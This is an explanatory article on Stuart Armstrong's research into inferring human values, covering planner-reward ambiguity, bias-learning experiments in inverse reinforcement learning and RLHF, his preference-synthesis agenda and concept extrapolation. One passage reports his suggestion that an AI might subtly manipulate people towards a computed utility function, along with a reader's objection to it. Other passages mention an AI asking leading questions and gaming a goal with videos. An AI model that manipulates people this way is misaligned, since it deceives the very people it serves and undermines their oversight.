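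Armstrong expects the modules to fail outside typical situations, for instance with AIs or with people who have drastically modified themselves. The modules also vary between cultures. He cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by the person's character, while Indians pointed more to circumstances. Programmers use their own modules without realising it. For example, someone who trains a clickbait detector collects examples of articles that people will click on but don't really want to read, and adjusts the program until its output looks right. Both steps build the programmer's judgement about what readers want into the detector. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he doubts that the detector will work well on new kinds of material.

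A commenter called Veedrac accepted that simplicity can't be used to distinguish the pair (p, R) from (−p, −R), but objected that Armstrong hadn't shown the same for two physical people, one who competently pursues good outcomes and one who pursues bad outcomes so incompetently that good ones result. Armstrong replied that attributing preferences to an agent is a stance an observer takes towards it, rather than a fact about the agent. This is like the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Armstrong's view, a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, without being wrong.

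If Veedrac's two people have identical brains, Armstrong is right, because no measure of physical simplicity can distinguish between them. If they have different brains that produce the same behaviour, simplicity may well favour one brain, but someone would still have to label its parts.

People already share the assumptions, so Armstrong hoped to copy them instead of deriving them from first principles. This is why he called the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that the assumptions people use are just as hard to identify as their preferences. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but he thought someone could do both by looking inside the algorithm and assuming that the judgements of better and worse in people's mental models count as preferences. His research agenda starts from that assumption.

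### A few obvious constraints

Perhaps a handful of uncontroversial assumptions would be enough. For example, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues against the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex, because many of them follow from others. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from that, that she values not having the flu. Both inferences rest on one assumption, that people choose means to suit their ends. This argument makes learning values seem much easier, but it doesn't conflict with Armstrong's, since instrumental rationality is itself a normative assumption.

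Readers of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* tried to write down a sufficient set of normative assumptions. One proposed that the planner should obtain far more reward than chance would and should run quickly. The same reader then noticed that this tends to select simple instrumental goals (goals that are only means to something else), such as maximising entropy. Another worried about what would happen if people were unknowingly making a dystopia more likely than random actions would. A machine that assumed people do better than chance would infer that they wanted the dystopia.

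The reader who had argued from the knife and the sandwich also thought that simple constraints might do. Armstrong replied that he would need to see them stated explicitly, and suspected that they would look trickier the more explicit they became. The reader then offered a recipe. It uses a list of things people did and things they conspicuously didn't do, and scores each planner-reward pair on four criteria:

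1. The planner and reward function together predict the behaviour.
2. The reward function alone gives high scores to what people did and low scores to what they didn't.
3. The planner is simple.
4. The reward function is simple.

The first and fourth criteria count most, and the indifferent pair gets the highest possible score on both, because its planner reproduces the behaviour exactly and its reward function is zero. This result confirms Armstrong's suspicion. Changing the weights might fix the problem, but somebody would have to know which weights were right.

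In his 2020 post, Armstrong described a scenario in which people need to label only a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias". These labels let the machine interpret psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels, from which it learns the rest of what it needs. In his pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste, and the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A few labels would then fail to generalise however intelligent the machine was, and it would treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour that it could have predicted.

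### Experiments on how much must be assumed

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data. They simulated agents moving around random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network used 8,000 demonstrations to learn how the agents planned and what they wanted. Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function.

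| What the learner assumed or was told | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of the tasks | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to optimal, so training starts from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Neither the rewards nor that the agent is close to optimal | 2.6% |

Without the optimal starting point, the network recovered almost nothing about what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their actions better. For the optimal agent, its accuracy on new grids was 72.4 per cent, against 63.6 per cent with the starting point. This is as one would expect from Armstrong's argument, although the agents were simulated and far simpler than people. Using learned planners also made the inferred rewards worse. For the optimal agent, these rewards were worth roughly 87 per cent of the maximum, compared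 with 98.1 per cent with an exact planner.

Assuming that people are nearly rational is therefore useful, but how accurate the assumption must be depends on which model of behaviour the learner uses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that assumes one model of behaviour while the person follows another. They found that a learner that assumes optimality tolerates no error in that assumption. Noisy rationality tolerates many kinds of error, but none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less the person values later rewards. For example, a learner that overestimates how far ahead someone plans may see them saving nothing and conclude that they don't mind being poor in old age.

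In that first analysis, any difference in how two reward functions rank policies counted as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the difference between reward functions as a distance from 0 to 1, designed to be small only when it is safe to pursue one in place of the other. They concluded that even very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

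More recent work mostly chooses its assumptions more carefully. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that the person improves with practice, rather than that they already act well. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring what such a person wants, and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality still returns a well-defined reward function when the person isn't noisily rational, but that function may not be the person's own.

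Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that irrational behaviour can make rewards easier to infer if the learner models the irrationality correctly, a result cited in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the 2018 theorem as a reason to be wary of learning from demonstrations alone. Xing's result shows that comparisons have the same problem, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on comparisons, also needs a model of how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead test whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in a way that better fits the model.

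In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues used one language model to detect biased feedback while training another. They used questions that often lead people into well-known errors. For example, after reading about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, people tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The first model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and training gave likely biased choices less weight by lowering β, the rationality parameter. On the larger of two datasets, the resulting model answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for the untrained model and about 1.8 per cent for models trained with a fixed β.

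Horter and colleagues expect that judges can do this because language models learn from text that includes descriptions of biases. This is close to Armstrong's optimistic scenario, and the expectation seems to hold for many biases. For all 21 types of bias that the judge identified with over 85 per cent accuracy, results improved by more than 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed β. For the four types that it identified with less than 55 per cent accuracy, results improved by at most one point.

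For the larger dataset, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge had the biased and unbiased answers the wrong way round, and reversed its scores where it had. This matters for Armstrong's argument because a small amount of labelling settled a question of sign, much as the regret assumption did for the sword. But these questions came with an answer key, and Linda's case has a right answer because it is a matter of probability. The experiment doesn't test whether a language model could judge which of someone's wants are genuine when there is no answer key. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated choices risks paternalism. They defend doing so only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

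## Research Agenda v0.9: building a utility function from partial preferences

Nobody has a definitive record of what a person wants, so Armstrong's research agenda proposes a way to construct one. His procedure takes a person H at roughly one moment and produces a *utility function*, U_H, which scores possible histories of the world by how well they satisfy that person's preferences at the time. He wanted an adequate result and warned that looking for an elegant one could sacrifice real preferences. In 2019, he estimated that this approach had over a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI, and that there was a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches.

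### Preferences as parts of mental models

The building blocks are *partial preferences*. Someone has a partial preference when they use a mental model of some small part of the world to contrast two situations along one axis, keeping everything else constant. Examples include "I wish I were rich" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of someone who would rather take a friend to the cinema. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting the preference.

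Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because people lie about what they want and often act against it. He says that when people know they are lying, they know it because their words differ from what they are modelling internally. He calls this definition of preferences a normative assumption and says that nothing about the universe requires anyone to adopt it.

The definition avoids the 2018 theorem because that theorem is about behaviour, and mental models are inside the brain. The learner must still be able to recognise a mental model among the neurons.

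### Finding the preferences and their weights

Armstrong would identify what the parts of a mental model stand for by testing how they correlate with the world. If a researcher thinks a pattern of neural firing represents rabbits, they can check whether it predicts that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. If a pattern labelled "hunger" occurs only when the person is having sex, the label is wrong.

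Correlation can't distinguish things that always occur together. Armstrong thinks this matters little in ordinary life, where each concept has a "web of connotations" (other concepts that normally vary with it). He sees a greater danger in overfitting, because a researcher could define an internal variable so intricate that it matches almost anything.

The procedure also needs to know how strongly the person holds each preference, which Armstrong calls its weight. People have only a few partial preferences in mind at any moment, so he fills the gaps with *one-step hypotheticals*, short questions about imagined situations. They have to be short because a question can create the preference it is meant to reveal, and an AI that will later maximise U_H might ask leading questions to make its own job easier. (He thinks there are ways to remove that incentive.)

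*Simple and composite partial preferences* uses the example of the fire at Notre-Dame, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could go in to save it, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Deciding whether they should go in can take a long chain of reasoning and may involve several mental models. Armstrong wants to distinguish preferences formed this way, which he calls composite, from simple ones.

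Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because the usual connotations of a concept may no longer hold. Sometimes the connotations are still useful. For example, people who want "natural" products often assume they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to extend to unfamiliar worlds than "natural" is.

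The procedure also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a person because they expect the relationship to make them happy and respected, U_H includes the happiness and respect. An AI would then steer them away from that relationship if it would bring neither.

Preferences about a life far from one's present one are harder to determine. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers a person who might end up poor. Their preferences once poor could depend on whether the cause was medical bankruptcy, alcoholism or a dubious investment, and an AI could influence which of these happened. Using the person's present preferences avoids that problem, but they may later resent what their past self wanted.

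### Generalising, normalising and adding

The procedure next groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group into a preference that compares all possible worlds by one criterion. For example, fear of a mugging might become an aversion to violence and theft everywhere. Armstrong thought standard machine-learning techniques could do this, though he expected the usual problems with them.

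The procedure must put these preferences on a common scale before adding them, because otherwise multiplying one utility function by 100 would let it outweigh the rest. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no method with all the formal properties he wanted. He was using *mean-max normalisation*, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. The procedure then multiplies each preference by its weight and adds the results. Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from the sum, since few preferences are exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

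A *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences, can then raise or lower the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nora's preference to join in at a party has weight 3 and her preference to stay healthy has weight 2. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), drinking scores 1 for joining in and 0 for health, while staying sober scores the reverse. Drinking therefore wins by 3 to 2. But Nora also has a meta-preference against letting company sway her. If this halves the weight of joining in to 1.5, staying sober wins by 2 to 1.5.

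These results depend on the scale. Suppose that Nora could also stay at home, which is healthy but doesn't count as joining in, and that the three outcomes count equally towards the average.

| Scale | Weights (join in, stay healthy) | Drink at the party | Stay sober at the party | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 0, best 1 | 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst 0, best 1 | 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
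| Average 0, best 1 | 3, 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average 0, best 1 | 1.5, 2 | −2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With mean-max normalisation, drinking loses even without the meta-preference. Two of the three outcomes are healthy, so the average health score is close to the maximum, and the one unhealthy outcome scores −2 for health before weighting. If we remove staying at home from the list, drinking wins again, by 1 to −1. Whether Nora should drink at the party therefore depends on whether the calculation includes staying at home, which she isn't considering.

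Armstrong accepts that small changes to the method can greatly change the outcome, but he expects them to have little effect on how good the outcome is. In the interview, he imagines someone divided equally between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. Shifting the balance to 45–55 could make an AI build a very different world, but someone who was roughly undecided shouldn't consider either world a disaster. This is reasonable when preferences are nearly balanced, but Armstrong hopes it holds for the whole procedure and hasn't proved that it does.

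Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity separately because he considers them more fragile. An example is wanting to understand black holes oneself, as opposed to wanting somebody to understand them. By default, he would combine identity preferences with something like a smoothed minimum, so that doing very well on one can't fully make up for doing terribly on another.

### Letting people change the method

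Meta-preferences don't automatically outrank ordinary preferences. A vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person. To avoid circular references, each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it in an ordering.

Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want higher-level preferences to count for more. The procedure combines these meta-preferences by its default method, then uses the result to change how it combines the preferences below them. Armstrong starts with a default so that the procedure always reaches an answer. Otherwise "I want a simple moral system" might reinforce itself, because it is a simple preference. He allows people to ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, but not to demand that U_H be simple, since that would dictate the result.

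Finally, the designers check U_H against a few global criteria, because some fears don't fit easily into the format of partial preferences. One example is the fear of a "siren world", which looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible. A strong preference against killing everyone, by contrast, should already have pushed the synthesis away from that outcome. Armstrong would also run the synthesis in toy environments to see whether it behaves as expected. He warns designers to notice when they are replacing the person's criteria with their own.

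### Why the result is a utility function

Human preferences are nothing like a utility function, but Armstrong wants to build one from them because a utility function tends to stay stable when an agent can modify itself. In the interview, he describes someone who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie. If they also prefer mousse to maple pie, they could keep trading in a circle forever. In practice they notice and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. He would rather settle on consistent preferences at the start than leave them to such accidents.

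A reader of the agenda was unconvinced that a utility function is the right kind of object. A designer who wants a *corrigible* robot, one that accepts correction, may know how to score the way the robot makes decisions, but a utility function scores states of the world. Translating one into the other takes several steps, and each can introduce errors.

Armstrong holds that utility functions can represent almost anything. For example, a utility function for a rule-based morality could assign 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. He concedes that this would behave like a constraint and that something might get lost in practice while constructing the function, so the reader's worry about errors remains.

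*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects preferences as the target of alignment. On this view, people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, so comparisons between options alone don't show how to extend a preference to new cases. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. The paper proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms.

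Armstrong's agenda can answer part of this criticism. His partial preferences come with mental models, which contain more than comparisons, and U_H can take account of history, including promises. But his weighted sum assumes that a person's values share a scale. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he agreed that, for most people, the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined. He thought this mattered little, because most answers people might give wouldn't lead to a world without art or a world without people. Following social norms avoids the sum, but someone still has to decide what a good assistant would do.

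### Limits that Armstrong acknowledges

U_H represents a person's preferences at one moment. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the influence of passing urges but leave more room for manipulation. The procedure removes factual errors but doesn't make the person's values more moral, so a cruel person's U_H will include cruel preferences.

Armstrong avoids refining preferences until they are perfectly consistent, because simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent and valuable ones may be lost in the process. He illustrates this with an imagined version of himself who keeps wanting to become more compassionate. This version comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes humanity because people damage mountains.

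Combining several people's utility functions is a separate task. The obvious method is to add them, but *Combining individual preference utility functions* notes that many preferences concern how other people live, including wishes to spread a religion or culture. Armstrong has suggested removing preferences for harming others, such as wanting to lower someone into boiling acid. He finds the boundary unclear, though, since enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess seems fine to him.

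Preferences that refer to their own weight remain an unsolved problem. The most worrying in practice is the wish to reject any values that someone else assigns. Armstrong expects people to reject a computer's account of their preferences whatever it contains, so he suggests involving them in constructing it. If U_H seems safe, he also suggests that perhaps the AI should subtly manipulate people towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. The suggestion also fits poorly with the rest of the agenda, which tries to stop the AI from influencing the preferences it is learning.

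He also has no definition of moral growth that fully distinguishes it from random drift, though many people want to keep growing.

### How much machine learning can supply

One reader doubted that machine learning could generalise partial preferences at all. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and considered this a very hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet solve it, but replied that it belonged with symbol grounding, an earlier step in the agenda. Moving the problem there doesn't make it easier, because testing correlations in ordinary life won't reveal whether an unfamiliar machine is conscious.

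The discussion of the earlier post *A theory of human values* raised a related problem. If the philosopher William MacAskill works out his values by doing philosophy, an AI that correctly extracts his meta-preferences would seem to need to learn philosophy too. One-step hypotheticals make this harder because, to prevent manipulation, they exclude long arguments.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* would leave more of the work to large models. Its author likes the agenda more than most proposals but compares it to early image recognition, when researchers designed features by hand, until bigger models with more computing power outperformed those features. The author also distrusts the meta-preference steps, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

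In the interview, Armstrong replied to the comparison by saying that image-recognition researchers can check whether a system gives the right answers, so they can let data decide how strongly the system should favour simple explanations. No such check exists for human preferences, because anyone who could compare the result with the right answer would already have solved the problem. *Some Comments* prefers bigger models, but its author agrees on the central point, saying in the discussion below the post that training data doesn't determine how to generalise beyond it and that someone has to supply the extra information.

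Nobody could compute U_H exactly, since it involves the answers to millions of questions nobody has asked, but Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation would avoid the worst outcomes. Suppose an AI considered ending all meaningful human relationships because they can be painful. People can easily see that this isn't what they want, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. Another reader pointed out that this assumes the ideal procedure captures what people care about in the first place. Armstrong pointed to the agenda's arguments for this assumption but agreed that it needed more research.

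### Toy models and concept extrapolation

Armstrong later tested parts of the agenda in simplified models. *Toy model piece 4 partial preferences re re visited* recounts that his original definition of a partial preference divided the world into foreground and background. Under that definition, someone who prefers ice cream to a kick in the groin would prefer any world with the ice cream to an otherwise identical world with the kick. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* instead uses preorders, which can rank some worlds and leave others unranked. Preorders also allow circular preferences, as when someone thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as one travels clockwise around the coast.

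*Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* turns the addition step into a fitting problem. A partial preference i with weight w_i tries to set the distance between the two outcomes it compares. If it ranks A below B, a candidate utility function U has an "energy" that measures how far it departs from that distance:

$$E_i(U)=\sum_{A<_iB}\Big(w_i\big(\hat U_i(B)-\hat U_i(A)\big)-\big(U(B)-U(A)\big)\Big)^2$$

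Here Û_i is the normalised utility function for that preference alone. Let x be how much higher U scores Nora's drinking than her staying sober. Her wish to join in pulls x towards 3, and her wish to stay healthy pulls it towards −2. The total energy, (3 − x)² + (2 + x)², is lowest at x = 0.5, so U ranks drinking higher. Halving the first weight moves the minimum to −0.25, so U ranks staying sober higher.

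*Toy model #6* considers how far a person's own rationality should settle conflicts between their preferences. Armstrong notes that people don't always change their views just because they can't find the flaw in an argument, and he wouldn't want them to.

*Preference synthesis illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) applies the method to the Star Wars films. When asked why he had left out *Solo*, Armstrong said that he didn't consider it a core film and would have placed it just below *Revenge of the Sith*. Choosing which films to include is also a normative decision.

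By 2022, Armstrong had left the Future of Humanity Institute for a company called Aligned AI and was working on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its old definition no longer works. This work developed from what he had told the Future of Life Institute was the hardest problem, that people have no settled preferences about situations they have never considered. People's values are also contradictory, changeable and easy to manipulate, but he thought those problems were relatively manageable.

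On AXRP, Armstrong explained the idea with a set of photographs. Every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so an AI rewarded for happy images could be learning about the faces or the words. If it later becomes able to change the words, they may no longer match the faces. Aligned AI published a benchmark that tests whether a system can notice this ambiguity and produce several possible interpretations of its reward.

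Armstrong also learned from working on images how to choose which candidates to consider. In another task, each image shows the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use any curve in either digit. Unlabelled images that mix different digits show which features can vary separately, and therefore which interpretations are worth distinguishing. Armstrong said his team could do this with fairly standard training methods and hoped to extend the work to reinforcement learning.

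He also hoped that concept extrapolation would help with symbol grounding. An AI trained on videos of happy people could satisfy its goal perfectly by filling the universe with such videos. He believed that the next simplest explanation of the training data would be real people being happy, so an AI that ruled out the videos as its goal would find this one without much trouble. He said he hadn't proved this.

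Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked how a system should choose among endless possible extrapolations. For example, someone who wants a high bank balance might want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a constantly growing record of transactions, reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless the person's preferences or behaviour hint at them. He acknowledged that people use their own judgement to decide which changes are relevant.
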